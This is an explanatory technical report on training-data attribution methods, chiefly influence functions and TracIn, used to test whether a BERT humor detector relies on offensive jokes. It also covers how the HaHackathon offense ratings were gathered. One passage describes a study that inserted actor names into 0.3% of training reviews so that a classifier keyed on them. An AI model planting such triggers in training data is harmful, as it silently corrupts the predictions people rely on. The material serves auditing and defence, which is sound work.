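# Using training-data attribution to detect whether a text classifier relies on offensive examples

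## What it means for a classifier to rely on offensive training data

A text classifier assigns each text one of a fixed set of labels. A humor detector, for instance, labels a short text "humorous" or "not humorous". Developers train it on examples that people have already labeled. If many of the texts labeled humorous are jokes that insult women, the detector may learn to treat insults to women as a sign of humor. Training-data attribution methods estimate how much each training example contributed to a model's prediction. Developers can use them to look for this problem by ranking the training examples by contribution and checking whether the top ones are unusually offensive.

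Li, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *This joke is [MASK]*, ran that check on a humor detector and concluded that such models "could rely on offense to determine humor". They worried that a virtual assistant asked for a joke might tell a sexist one, which it should not do even if some users would laugh. But "rely" can mean several things, and each requires different evidence.

### How a classifier learns from labeled texts

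For every training example, the model outputs a probability for each label. The loss is a number that grows as the probability of the correct label shrinks. With cross-entropy, the usual choice, a probability of 0.9 for the correct label gives a loss of about 0.1, and a probability of 0.1 gives about 2.3. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps that lower the average loss over all training examples. Using any property of the texts that helps predict the labels lowers the loss, whether or not the developers would approve of it.

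Most classifiers are built from an existing model. Li and colleagues started from BERT, a 2018 language model whose base version has about 110 million parameters. Its developers had pretrained it on a large body of unlabeled text by hiding 15% of the words and word pieces and training the model to fill them in. Two common ways to turn such a model into a humor detector are fine-tuning and prompting. Fine-tuning adds a new classifier layer with random starting values and trains the whole model on the labeled jokes. Prompting leaves the model unchanged and rephrases the task as filling in a missing word. Li and colleagues appended "That is" and a blank to each text, then compared the probabilities of "funny" and "normal" as the missing word.

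Prompting in this sense still trains the model's parameters on the labeled examples, so it makes sense to ask which examples mattered. Its advantage over fine-tuning is that it doesn't require training a new layer from scratch. With 16 training examples, prompting reached 68% accuracy and fine-tuning reached 58%. With all 8,000, both reached about 91%.

Before it is trained on the labeled jokes, BERT has already learned associations from its pretraining text, possibly including some between women and ridicule. An audit that ranks only the labeled jokes does not cover that text.

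### Target signal and spurious signal

The target signal is the property of a text that the classifier is supposed to detect, here humor. A spurious signal is any other property that correlates with the label in the training data. For example, the word "Spielberg" correlates with positive movie reviews, though the name itself expresses no opinion (Wang and Culotta, 2020, *Identifying Spurious Correlations for Robust Text Classification*).

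Whether offense is a spurious signal of humor depends partly on the definition of "spurious". *Combining Feature and Instance Attribution to Detect Artifacts* (Pezeshkpour, Singh and colleagues, 2021) calls a feature an artifact if it correlates with the label in the training data but would not in an ideal sample of the task. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) uses a broader definition, in which a correlation is spurious whenever the feature is irrelevant to the task, whether the correlation exists in the world or comes from the way someone collected the data. One of the oldest theories of humor holds that people laugh from a sense of superiority over others. If that is even partly right, some correlation between humor and offense would remain in an ideal sample, and offense would not be an artifact under the narrower definition. A developer who wants a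 detector that does not treat contempt as a sign of humor therefore has to use the broader one.

The way the humor data was collected also helped link offensiveness with humor. Li and colleagues drew their texts from *SemEval-2021 Task 7* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2021), a set of 10,000 texts, 80% from Twitter and 20% from an online collection of short jokes. To include offensive material, Meaney and colleagues picked 1,000 jokes that targeted a group associated with hate speech. They picked another 1,000 that mentioned such a group without targeting it, so that a model could not simply learn the keywords. The two sources still differed in both humor and offensiveness. Almost all the texts from the joke collection in the test set counted as humorous, compared with about half of the tweets. Over 60% of the tweets had an offense rating of 0.1 or less on a scale from 0 to 5, compared with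 under 10% of the texts from the joke collection. Offensive texts therefore came disproportionately from the joke collection, where almost every text counted as humorous.

In this data, offensiveness is a clue that a text is a joke, but the more offensive jokes were rated less funny. The correlation was weak overall (−0.16) and stronger within the joke collection (−0.42).

### Why test accuracy does not settle the matter

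Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on held-out data, meaning labeled texts that they set aside before training. These texts normally come from the same pool as the training texts, so they contain the same accidental patterns.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates the problem with pictures of stars and moons. In the training pictures, stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and moons at the top left or bottom right. A small network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but dropped to random guessing when the shapes moved to other places, because it had learned location instead of shape. No test on pictures with the original arrangement could have exposed this, since location and shape give the same answers there. A humor detector that has learned to treat offensive texts as jokes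 is similarly hard to expose when the offensive texts in the test set are also mostly jokes.

A classifier can learn such a rule from very little data. In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) inserted one actor's name into positive movie reviews and another's into negative ones, altering only 0.3% of about 25,000 training reviews. The resulting classifier, built on the language model GPT-2, had an unremarkable 77% accuracy on reviews with their original names. Putting the "negative" actor into positive reviews lowered accuracy on those reviews from 84% to 54%, and putting the "positive" actor into negative reviews lowered it from 70% to 33%. With the names in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified every review that contained the actor associated with the opposite label. Even a name that appeared with its usual label only 80% of the time, in far fewer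 reviews, lowered accuracy by four points.

In *Debiasing NLP models and datasets with influence functions*, a master's thesis on the same humor detector, Li (2022) counted 46 strongly offensive texts among 1,529 training examples about gender and other topics. That is 3%, well above the share that was enough for a classifier to rely on an actor's name, though a name is a far more uniform cue than offense, which comes in many wordings. Li had balanced these examples so that texts about gender were equally common among humorous and non-humorous ones. The detector therefore could not predict the label from the word "woman" alone, but it could still use contempt for women as a cue.

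### Three meanings of "relies on"

The claim that a humor detector relies on offensive training data may mean, first, that the training examples with the highest influence scores for a given test text are more offensive than other training examples. An attribution method assigns an influence score to a pair of one training example and one test example. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (Han, Wallace and Tsvetkov, 2020) explains that a positive score means that removing the training example should lower the model's confidence in its prediction. Attribution addresses this claim directly, because once the scores exist, an auditor only has to look up how offensive the top examples are.

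A stronger claim is that the classifier's predictions would change if the offensive examples were removed. Attribution methods try to estimate that change. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) defines attribution in terms of how a prediction would change if a particular training example were altered or removed. The direct way to find out is to remove the example and retrain, but doing this for every example is far too slow. *Concept Influence* (2026) divides the field into methods that retrain on several subsets of the data and methods that use gradients to estimate the effect of retraining. The best-known of these estimates is the influence function, an old statistical tool that *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) adapted to modern machine learning.

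An estimate of how removing training examples would change a prediction can be wrong, and the effect is harder to predict for a group of examples than for one. Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, used influence functions to search for the smallest set of training examples whose removal would flip a given prediction, then retrained to check. On hate-speech detection, with a simple classifier that took BERT's representations as input, the search found a set for 53% of test texts, and retraining flipped the prediction for 44%. About one in six of the predicted flips therefore did not happen, even though the approximation works well for this type of model.

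The third claim is that the detector gives a new text a higher probability of "humorous" because the text is offensive. This is what matters to the system's users, and attribution does not measure it. Testing it requires changing the offensive content of a text, keeping the rest as similar as possible, and checking whether the output changes. Pezeshkpour and colleagues ran this kind of test on movie reviews that contained a numerical rating such as "8/10". Deleting the rating flipped 9% of the predictions, and replacing it with an extreme rating of the opposite kind flipped 38%.

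Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automated this kind of test. A language model proposes surface patterns, a statistical filter keeps those that correlate with a label, and another language model edits each pattern out of a text while leaving the correct label unchanged. They applied it to a task in which the classifier judges whether one sentence follows from another. Of ten patterns that correlated with the labels, the BERT classifier depended on nine, while a classifier built on RoBERTa, a later relative of BERT, depended on only six. One pattern correlated very strongly with a label, with an odds ratio of 10, but neither classifier used it. So a correlation between offense and humor in the training data shows only that a detector could have learned the rule. The edits often removed several patterns at once, so they can overstate the effect of any single one.

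### How the three claims come apart

In the thesis, Li explicitly assumes that if the most influential examples contain gender bias, the model is biased and its predictions may depend heavily on those examples. Han and colleagues were more careful. They considered finding a suspicious feature among the influential examples a "necessary" but not a "sufficient" condition for concluding that the model exploited it.

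An influence score is for a whole example, so it doesn't show which property of the example mattered. Suppose that the detector correctly recognizes a harmless riddle about why birds fly south, and that a sexist riddle ranks near the top of its influential examples. The sexist riddle may rank there because it is sexist, or because it is a question followed by a short, silly answer. Yang and colleagues found a similar case in movie reviews. Their classifier wrongly judged a favorable review negative, and removing a single training example would have reversed the prediction. That example was a hostile review that also mentioned sex and drugs.

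Offensive text near the top of the ranking may not be necessary for the detector to respond to offense. A pretrained model may already associate insults with jokes before it receives its first labeled example. Removing a handful of offensive jokes may also change nothing if hundreds of similar ones remain.

### When offense is what the classifier should detect

A toxicity detector is trained to detect offense, so when it correctly flags an insult, its influential training examples should include insults. A high average offense score among the top-ranked examples would be a warning sign in a humor detector, but it is expected in a working toxicity detector.

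One suspicious finding is that the detector relies on offensive training texts mislabeled "harmless", which can teach it to let similar texts through. Another is that it treats harmless properties as signs of toxicity. Pezeshkpour and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned to treat African American Vernacular English and exclamation marks as toxic, and so may flag a friendly "yo! that's sick". Ravuru and Srivastava trained a BERT classifier on a large set of online comments and found that its accuracy was 93% on average but 59% in the worst of sixteen groups, each a combination of one label and one demographic identity mentioned in the text.

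The two kinds of signal are not always easy to separate. Ravuru and Srivastava found that sentiment classifiers did not depend on any of the correlated words they tested. They had expected this, because words like "wonderful" are how people express the sentiment that the task measures. Derogatory language was among the features that their toxicity classifiers exploited, even though, by the same reasoning, derogatory words are part of a toxicity detector's target signal. The likely explanation is that the edit used in the test removes the derogatory words but is supposed to leave the comment toxic. A detector whose confidence drops after this edit is right to count such words as evidence but relies on them too heavily, and it would tend to miss veiled offense, meaning offensive text without openly offensive words.

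### The steps of an audit

For a humor detector, where offense is the suspected spurious signal, the audit runs as follows.

1. Choose the test texts. Li and colleagues drew 50 at random and treated humorous and non-humorous ones separately. Pezeshkpour and colleagues recommend a standard held-out set or a small set of deliberately difficult texts, and regard building a useful one as the hardest part of the work.
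2. Compute an influence score for every training example with respect to each test text, and rank the examples.
3. Give the top examples an offense score, a number for how offensive a text is, from human raters or from another model. Li and colleagues looked at the top 10, 30 and 50.
4. Compare the average with a baseline. Li and colleagues used the average of the whole training set. If humorous examples are more offensive across the board, a stricter choice is the same-label baseline, the average offense score of all training examples with the same label as the influential ones.
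5. Change the suspect examples, train again, and measure what changes. In the thesis, Li removed 100 influential and offensive examples in one version and swapped their gender words in another, "mother" for "father" and so on.

Steps 2 to 4 test the claim about the ranking, and the retraining in step 5 tests whether predictions depend on the data. Neither shows how the detector responds to offense in a new text unless the auditor also varies the offensiveness of the test texts. Pezeshkpour and colleagues end their proposed procedure with that kind of check, editing the texts to see whether the predictions change accordingly.

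## How influence scores are computed

Leave-one-out retraining directly tests a training example's contribution, but it takes one training run per example. Han and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Fortifying Toxic Speech Detectors Against Veiled Toxicity*, trained a BERT-based toxicity detector on 12,000 texts in about ten minutes. Retraining without each text in turn would have taken 83 days on the same graphics card.

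Li's humor training set is much smaller, with 1,529 texts, so a full round of leave-one-out runs at the same speed would take only about 32 hours. But one round is not enough, because random choices in training, such as the order of the examples, can change the loss on the test text more than removing a single training text does. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) repeated the training with 50 random seeds to measure the effect of 50 single removals from a set of 1,024 texts. Repeating the humor runs 50 times would take more than two months.

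### Deriving the influence function

Koh and Liang avoid retraining by working out what a very small change in one example's weight would do. Let z₁ to zₙ be the n training examples, each a text with its label, and let w be the list of the model's parameters. L(z, w) is the loss on example z. Training looks for the parameters ŵ that minimize the average loss:

R(w) = (1/n) · [L(z₁, w) + … + L(zₙ, w)]

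Adding ε · L(z, w) to this average, where z is a training example and ε is a small number, gives z slightly more weight and moves the minimum from ŵ to ŵ + Δ. Setting ε to −1/n cancels z's share of the average, which amounts to deleting z.

The gradient of a loss, written ∇L, is a list with one number per parameter: the rate at which the loss rises as that parameter increases. At a minimum the gradient is zero, so

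∇R(ŵ + Δ) + ε · ∇L(z, ŵ + Δ) = 0

For a small Δ, the first term is approximately ∇R(ŵ) + HΔ. H is the Hessian, the table of second derivatives of R at ŵ, which describes how the gradient changes as the parameters move. ∇R(ŵ) is zero because ŵ was the original minimum. The second term is approximately εg, where g is the gradient of the loss on z at ŵ. That leaves HΔ + εg ≈ 0, and therefore

Δ ≈ −ε · H⁻¹g

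where H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian. The last step is the chain rule. If t is the gradient of the loss on the test text, moving the parameters by Δ changes that loss by about t · Δ, the sum of the products of matching entries:

change in test loss ≈ −ε · (t · H⁻¹g)

The influence score is t · H⁻¹g. When it is positive, giving the training example more weight lowers the test loss, and deleting the example raises the test loss by about 1/n times the score.

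The inverse Hessian accounts for what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training examples to the removal of z. If an example pushes the parameters in a direction that barely changes the loss on the other examples, this resistance is low and the example has a large influence. Examples with a high loss also tend to have large gradients, so outliers and mislabeled texts often score high.

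An auditor can also estimate the effect of replacing a training joke with a version that lacks the insult, by subtracting the original's score from the edited version's score. This difference is more informative about the role of offense than either score alone, because the effects of what the two versions share largely cancel out. Koh and Liang recommend the method for text, although their own editing experiments used images and hospital records.

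### Signs and labels

The sign of the score differs between papers. Koh and Liang report the change in test loss, so a positive score means the example raises the loss. Han and colleagues reverse the sign, so a positive score means the example supports the prediction. This report uses their convention. Li, Zhao and colleagues also follow it, but their printed formula omits the reversal and would rank the examples that most oppose a prediction first. The mistake is probably only in the printed formula, because they adapted Han and colleagues' code, and in the thesis, deleting examples with positive scores made the detector less confident, as expected if those examples support the prediction.

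Papers also differ in which label they use to compute the test loss, which matters when the classifier is wrong. Koh and Liang use the correct label, while Han and colleagues use the label that the model predicted. With only two labels, switching from one to the other reverses the direction of t and the whole ranking. An auditor who includes misclassified texts has to decide whether to look for the examples that contributed to the error or those that opposed it. Han and Tsvetkov deliberately used the wrong label, "harmless", to find the training texts that had taught their detector to miss offensive posts.

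### Making the calculation feasible for BERT

BERT has 110 million parameters, so its Hessian has about 12 quadrillion entries, which would fill 48 petabytes at four bytes each. The derivation assumes that training reached a minimum and that the loss is strictly convex, meaning bowl-shaped with a single lowest point. BERT's loss is not convex, and developers usually stop training before it reaches a minimum.

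The size problem has a neat solution. An auditor never needs H itself, only the vector s = H⁻¹t, which is the same for every training example. The score of each example is then s · g. Standard software can multiply the Hessian by any vector in about the time it takes to compute a gradient, without ever writing the Hessian down. Koh and Liang use such Hessian-vector products to estimate s with LiSSA, a method from 2017 that starts with r = t and repeatedly replaces r with

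t + r − Hr

If r stops changing, then Hr must equal t, so r is the desired vector, H⁻¹t. For example, with only one parameter, H = 0.5 and t = 1, the estimates are 1, 1.5, 1.75, 1.875 and so on, approaching the correct answer of 2. To save time, each step uses the Hessian of a few randomly drawn training examples instead of the full Hessian.

LiSSA diverges if H is too large, so users first scale the loss down. But it converges slowly if H is small. With H = 0.01, the estimate after 100 steps is only 64% of the true value. According to *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions*, accurate results often take thousands of steps.

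Damping adds a small number λ to the diagonal of the Hessian. It can make the Hessian invertible when some directions have zero or slightly negative curvature, and it speeds up LiSSA. Han and colleagues set λ to 0.003 so that the calculation would finish in a reasonable time. Han and Tsvetkov reused that value, as did the humor study. Damping also affects the scores. In a direction with curvature h, the calculation divides by h + λ instead of h, so directions with very low curvature count for less than they should. If λ is much larger than all the curvatures, the Hessian no longer matters, and t · g alone determines the ranking.

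Han and colleagues also froze BERT's word embeddings and the first 8 of its 12 layers, so training changed only the last four layers and the classifier on top, roughly 28 million parameters. Li, Zhao and colleagues did the same with the humor detector. The influence scores still cover every parameter that the labeled jokes changed. But they apply only to the partly frozen detector, so a developer who trains all twelve layers would need a new audit. Even with these reductions, scoring 10,000 training examples for one test text took Han and colleagues about ten minutes and 2,500 LiSSA steps. At that rate, 50 test texts would take more than eight hours.

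The last step is to z-normalize the scores for each test text by subtracting the average score over all training examples and dividing by the standard deviation. This puts different test texts on a common scale without changing the order of the training examples. It also moves the zero point, so a positive normalized score means that an example is more supportive than average, not necessarily that it is supportive. Han and colleagues note that when training has not converged, the raw scores may already be off by a constant, so their zero point was not very reliable to begin with. An audit of the top 10 or top 50 examples does not depend on the zero point.

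Newer work often replaces the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix, an approximation that has no negative curvature and is therefore always invertible once damped. EK-FAC makes this matrix manageable by treating each layer separately and building its curvature from two small matrices, one for the layer's inputs and one for the gradients at its outputs. For a BERT layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, these matrices have 768 and 3,072 rows, compared with 2.4 million for the layer's full matrix.

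### Scores that leave out the curvature

The simplest alternative is to drop the inverse Hessian and use the gradient product, t · g. This needs no LiSSA or damping, but it ignores the effect of the other training examples. Koh and Liang showed this with a classifier that distinguishes handwritten 1s from 7s. Without the Hessian, every 7 in the training set seemed to help the model recognize a given test 7, and every 1 seemed to hurt. With the Hessian, many of the 7s turned out to be harmful. The gradient product misses this because pixel values are never negative, so images with the same label can never have a negative product. Word counts are never negative either, so in a simple humor detector built on them, no humorous training text could count against a humorous prediction.

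*Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) introduces TracIn, which derives the gradient product from the steps of training instead of from the final trained model. When gradient descent takes a step on example z, it moves the parameters by −ηg, where η is the step size and g is the gradient of the loss on z. The test loss then falls by about η(t · g), where t is the gradient of the test loss. Adding this up over every step that used z estimates how much of the total fall in test loss came from z. With the exact change at each step instead of this approximation, the amounts for all training examples add up to the total fall.

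Replaying every step is impractical, so TracIn uses k checkpoints, copies of the model that developers save during training:

score = η₁(t₁ · g₁) + … + ηₖ(tₖ · gₖ)

Here t₁ and g₁ are the gradients at the first checkpoint, and so on. Han and Tsvetkov used three checkpoints, one after each pass through the data, and weighted them equally.

Leave-one-out retraining and TracIn measure different things, as duplicates show. Suppose a sexist joke appears twice in the training set, as jokes from the internet often do. Deleting one copy changes little because the other remains, so leave-one-out retraining gives both a score near zero. TracIn gives each copy credit for the training steps it caused. Garima and colleagues regard this as an advantage, and it is one for finding offensive material. But it is a drawback for predicting what would happen if a developer deleted a joke, because TracIn does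 not account for how the remaining data would compensate.

Its results also depend on which checkpoints are used, a choice that influence functions do not involve. Late checkpoints have tiny gradients and add little, and Garima and colleagues warn that using only the final model can give noisy scores. On an image task, different checkpoints highlighted mislabeled pictures from different classes, probably because the model learned the classes at different times. The formula also assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train BERT with a version of Adam, which rescales the step for each parameter. Garima and colleagues expect their formula to remain useful in such cases, and *dattri-LLM* (2026), a software library for attribution, offers a score designed for AdamW, a common version of Adam.

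Training texts that the model gets wrong have large gradients, so they appear near the top or bottom of the ranking for many unrelated test texts. Garima and colleagues filtered them out by hand before looking for patterns. Another remedy is to divide the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients, so that the score depends only on how closely their directions agree.

The embedding product multiplies the internal representations that the model computes for the probing text and a training example, before the classifier layer. It needs no gradients. Because it leaves out the labels, the losses and the training process, it measures similarity rather than influence. For an offensive probing text about the chastity of wives, Han and Tsvetkov's top result by embedding product was a harmless question on a similar topic, whether misandry counts as sexual harassment.

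### A worked example

A simple humor detector might have two features, each with a weight of 1: whether a text contains an offensive word and whether it contains a pun. The detector adds the weights of the features that are present and uses the logistic function, 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), to turn the sum x into a probability that the text is humorous. The gradient of the loss is the predicted probability minus the correct answer (1 for humorous, 0 for not), multiplied by the features.

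The test text has an offensive word and no pun, so its feature vector is (1, 0). Its label is "humorous". The model assigns it a 0.731 probability of being humorous, so its gradient is (0.731 − 1) · (1, 0) = (−0.269, 0). The table gives the influence scores of four training texts.

| Training text | Features | Label | Probability | Gradient | Gradient product | With inverse Hessian |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
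| Offensive joke | (1, 0) | humorous | 0.731 | (−0.269, 0) | +0.072 | +0.63 |
| Offensive joke with a pun | (1, 1) | humorous | 0.881 | (−0.119, −0.119) | +0.032 | +0.18 |
| Pure pun | (0, 1) | humorous | 0.731 | (0, −0.269) | 0 | −0.22 |
| Offensive non-joke | (1, 0) | not humorous | 0.731 | (0.731, 0) | −0.197 | −1.70 |

The offensive joke scores 0.269 × 0.269 = 0.072. The joke with both features scores less than half as much because the model already gives it an 88% chance of being humorous, so training on it changes the weights less. The pure pun shares no features with the test text, so it scores zero. The offensive non-joke has the strongest effect. The model gives it a 73% chance of being humorous, and correcting this large error would lower the weight of the offensive word.

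The last column treats the four texts as the entire training set and assumes that training on them would end at these weights, although it would not. Its numbers are on a different scale, so only signs and order are comparable. The order is the same, but the pure pun now counts against the prediction. If the weight on puns rises, it explains more of the humor label of the joke that has both features, so the weight on the offensive word falls. The gradient product does not capture this effect because it involves only two texts at a time.

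If the test text is instead a harmless pun, (0, 1), the gradient product ranks the pure pun first, at +0.072, and the offensive joke with a pun second, at +0.032. The other two examples score zero. The offensive joke ranks high for a text that contains no offense, only because the joke contains a pun.

### From a ranking to a test for a trait

In one demonstration, Koh and Liang used influence scores to trace errors whose cause they already knew. They trained a model to predict which of 20,000 diabetic patients would return to the hospital, after removing 20 of the 24 children from the data. Three of the remaining four had returned, and the model wrongly predicted that many other children would. The influence scores for one misclassified child revealed the cause, since the four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as any other patient. Inspecting the model's weights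 did not reveal it, because 14 of the 127 features had larger weights than the one for being a child.

Han and colleagues made such inspection quantitative. They suspected that BERT, when judging whether one sentence (the hypothesis) follows from another (the premise), relied on word overlap, the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. They trained BERT on 10,000 sentence pairs, then took 30 test pairs from a collection designed to expose this shortcut. In that collection, every word of the hypothesis appears in the premise, whether or not the hypothesis follows from it.

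For each test pair, the analysis computed the influence score and word overlap of every training pair, then fitted a quadratic curve to overlap as a function of influence. The curve is quadratic because, if a model relies on overlap, high-overlap training pairs with either label should strongly influence its prediction, some supporting it and others opposing it. High overlap should therefore appear at both ends of the influence ranking, giving a U-shaped curve with a positive quadratic coefficient. An irrelevant trait should give a coefficient of zero.

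The average coefficient was 0.00328 when the model predicted that the hypothesis followed and 0.00330 when it predicted that it did not. With coefficients of this size, the quadratic term alone would add about eight percentage points to the overlap of a training pair five standard deviations from the average influence. Han and colleagues concluded that the model had picked up on the overlap even when it predicted that the hypothesis did not follow. For 50 ordinary test pairs, the coefficient was 0.00065, about a fifth as large.

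They also changed the test texts. Adding "not" to a hypothesis that followed from its premise reduced the overlap coefficient from 0.00305 to 0.00053 and raised the negation coefficient from −0.00113 to 0.00027. Such a change in the coefficients is stronger evidence than a single coefficient because most of the text stays the same.

Deleting a word can also show whether it affects which training examples rank as most influential. On movie reviews, Han and colleagues deleted the word that most supported the model's prediction according to its gradient, then recomputed the ranking. Only 65% of the top 0.1% of training examples stayed there, compared with 84% after they deleted a word of middling importance. A humor audit could delete the offensive word from a joke. If the offensive training examples then drop out of the top of the ranking, that word probably put them there. The method may work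 less well where the label depends on how words combine. On the sentence pairs, the largest change came from deleting the word that most opposed the prediction.

Li, Zhao and colleagues used the average offense score of the top-ranked examples, which is simpler than the curve but covers only the supporting end of the ranking. In the worked example, the text with the strongest effect was an offensive non-joke at the very bottom, so an audit of the top alone would have missed it.

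### What the faster methods of 2025 and 2026 change

For large models, the gradients of the training examples take the most computation or storage. To score new test texts, an auditor must either compute these gradients again or have them stored. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (Heo, Rosser and Kim, 2026) reports that one training example's gradient takes 162 MB for GPT-2 and 16 GB for a model with 8 billion parameters. Most recent methods therefore store a compressed version.

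LoRIF builds on the earlier method LoGRA, which shrinks each layer's gradient by random projection. LoRIF stores each shrunken gradient, which is a table of numbers, as the product of two thin tables, often just one column and one row. It also keeps only the most important directions of the curvature. On a model with 7 billion parameters, LoRIF reduced storage from 1,639 to 81 GiB and the time for 1,000 test texts from 13 minutes to 36 seconds, with slightly worse results on a quality test. Li, Le and colleagues also ran it on a model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million training examples. Building the set of stored gradients still takes one gradient computation per training example.

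Heo and colleagues compress further by keeping only the sign of each number, which takes one bit, and a common scale for each part of the model. On GPT-2, their method predicted the results of retraining better than compression methods that used 16 times the storage. On models with up to 32 billion parameters, it used less than 16 KB per example and competed with methods that used over 100 times as much.

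*Traceprop* (2026) removes the separate pass over the training data. Training already computes a gradient for every example and then discards it, so the method saves a compressed copy of each one, along with the statistics it needs for the curvature. But developers have to set this up before they train.

*Influcoder* (Kachler, Sileo and Denis, 2026) replaces gradients with a small text encoder trained to reproduce the influence rankings of a large model with 4 billion parameters. The encoder scored training examples 35 times faster than gradients from the large model and 18 times faster than gradients from a smaller stand-in. In a search for 66 toxic examples among 10,000, the encoder took 126 seconds plus 247 seconds of setup, while the best gradient method took 80 minutes. On a measure of precision where 1 is perfect, the encoder scored 0.65 and the gradient method scored 0.66, while the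 same kind of encoder without the special training scored 0.54. The encoder's rankings leave out the curvature, and they get much worse on texts unlike those it was trained on.

Other researchers have prioritized accuracy. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) introduces ASTRA, which uses EK-FAC to reach an accurate inverse in fewer steps than LiSSA. MAGIC, a 2025 method, differentiates the test loss backward through the entire training run. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) reports that MAGIC predicts the effect of changing the training data almost perfectly. However, MAGIC requires a separate backward calculation for each test prediction, and the 2026 paper tries to spread that computation over many predictions.

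Storage is not an obstacle for a detector as small as the one in the humor study, because the uncompressed gradients of its trained layers for all the training texts would fit in less than 90 GB. An auditor of such a model would gain more from the accurate methods than from those that compress gradients.

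## How the offensiveness of a training example is measured

To find out whether influential examples are unusually offensive, an auditor needs an offense score for every training text. The result can depend on who judged the texts and exactly what they were asked.

### The ratings in the humor data

The humor dataset, HaHackathon, comes with offense scores from human raters. Meaney and colleagues had about 20 people rate each of the 10,000 texts, five from each of four age groups (18 to 25, 26 to 40, 41 to 55 and 56 to 70). They recruited the raters on Prolific, a website for paid research participants, and accepted only US citizens who were native English speakers. They asked raters whether a text was meant to be humorous, then "Is this text generally offensive?" and "Is this text personally offensive?" Anyone who answered yes to a question also gave a rating from 1 to 5.

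The instructions defined a generally offensive text as one that targets people simply for belonging to a group or would probably offend many people. A rater could therefore call a joke generally offensive without minding it. The personal question was about texts that hurt the rater, directly or on someone else's behalf. The published offense score is the average of all ratings from the general question only, with "no" counted as 0, so it runs from 0 to 5.

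Suppose that 3 of 20 raters give a joke the maximum of 5 and the other 17 answer "no". Its score is 15/20 = 0.75. A joke also scores 0.75 if 15 raters give it a 1 and the other 5 answer "no", so you can't tell from the average whether a joke deeply offends a few people or mildly offends most of them. An auditor who worries about jokes that deeply offend a minority needs the individual ratings, or at least the share of raters who answered "yes".

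*Don't Take it Personally* (Meaney, Wilson and colleagues, 2022) analyzes the same ratings and describes a rule that the original paper does not mention. Raters who said a text was not meant to be humorous were not asked about offense. A text is labeled "not humorous" only if more than half of its raters saw no humorous intention, since ties count as humorous, so with 20 raters, at most nine judged its offensiveness. If the missing answers count as 0, the text can score at most 9 × 5/20 = 2.25, while a humorous text can reach 5. If the average leaves the missing answers out, it is based on at most nine raters, all of whom thought the text was meant to be humorous.

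The offense scores of humorous and non-humorous texts are not strictly comparable, and part of the difference between them may come from the questionnaire. This is another reason to use the same-label baseline.

The quality checks may also have affected the scores. About 20 texts in each batch of 100 came from the joke collection, and Meaney and colleagues discarded a rater's batch if the rater called fewer than 60% of those jokes humorous. They discarded 301 of 2,364 batches. About half of the jokes made fun of a group, so a rater who refused to call any of those humorous would have scored about 50% at most and failed the check. There may have been few such raters, because the instructions told them to judge the text's intention, not whether they found it funny.

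### How the choice of texts shaped the scores

Meaney and colleagues looked for potentially offensive jokes by searching the joke collection for keywords related to sex, body, national origin, sexual orientation, race, ideology, religion and health. The non-humorous tweets came from celebrities, trivia accounts, accounts that quote films and television, and organizations that represent groups often targeted by hate speech. The organizations' tweets included words like "black" in friendly, serious contexts, so that a detector could not treat the words alone as a sign of a joke.

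These accounts were unlikely to post hostile text that wasn't a joke. The training data therefore contains many insults labeled "humorous" and probably few labeled "not humorous". In the worked example, insults labeled "not humorous" did the most to counter the association between offense and humor. The choice of accounts also partly explains why the tweets have much lower offense scores than the texts from the joke collection.

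Offense and humor ratings were negatively correlated in the joke collection but almost uncorrelated among the tweets (−0.03). Both correlations measure how offense relates to how funny people found texts that already counted as humorous. A detector that only predicts the label "humorous" is not trained on the ratings, so it cannot learn that offensive jokes tend to be less funny.

### How far the raters agreed

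Meaney and colleagues measured agreement between raters with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Alpha was 0.518 for offense, so raters disagreed about half as much as they would have by chance. It was higher for whether a text was humorous (0.736) and very low for how funny the text was (0.124).

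Alpha measures agreement between single ratings, and an average of 20 ratings is much more stable. If alpha is treated as the correlation between two raters' scores, the Spearman-Brown formula, a standard formula for averages, predicts that the average scores of two separate groups of 20 raters would have a correlation of about 0.96 for offensiveness and 0.74 for funniness. The offense scores are therefore fairly repeatable if the new raters resemble the original ones, who were mostly white and politically liberal.

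In their later paper, Meaney and colleagues found that women gave slightly higher offense ratings than men on average. When they compared the two groups' average scores for the same text, the men's score was higher in 47% of pairs for general offense, close to the 50% expected if there were no difference, and in 41% for personal offense. Raters aged 18 to 40 gave more low ratings for general offense, and those aged 56 to 70 were the most likely to give a 5.

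Men and women sometimes rated the same joke very differently. Women gave a joke about Japanese women's bodies an average of 4.2 for general offense, and men gave it 1.3. For a joke set outside a gay bar, the averages were 0.85 for women and 2.4 for men. Each average comes from roughly ten raters, and Meaney and colleagues looked for texts with large gaps, so chance probably exaggerates the differences. Among the 40 texts with the largest gaps, women tended to be more offended by aggressive texts and men by texts about religion.

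If older raters gave every text a higher score, it would barely affect the audit, because the scores of the influential examples and the baseline would rise together. Rater differences that depend on the topic are more serious. For example, an audit for sexist jokes could give a different result with women's ratings than with the average of all raters' scores. The organizers did not release the raters' age and gender with the competition data.

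### Labels and comparisons instead of ratings

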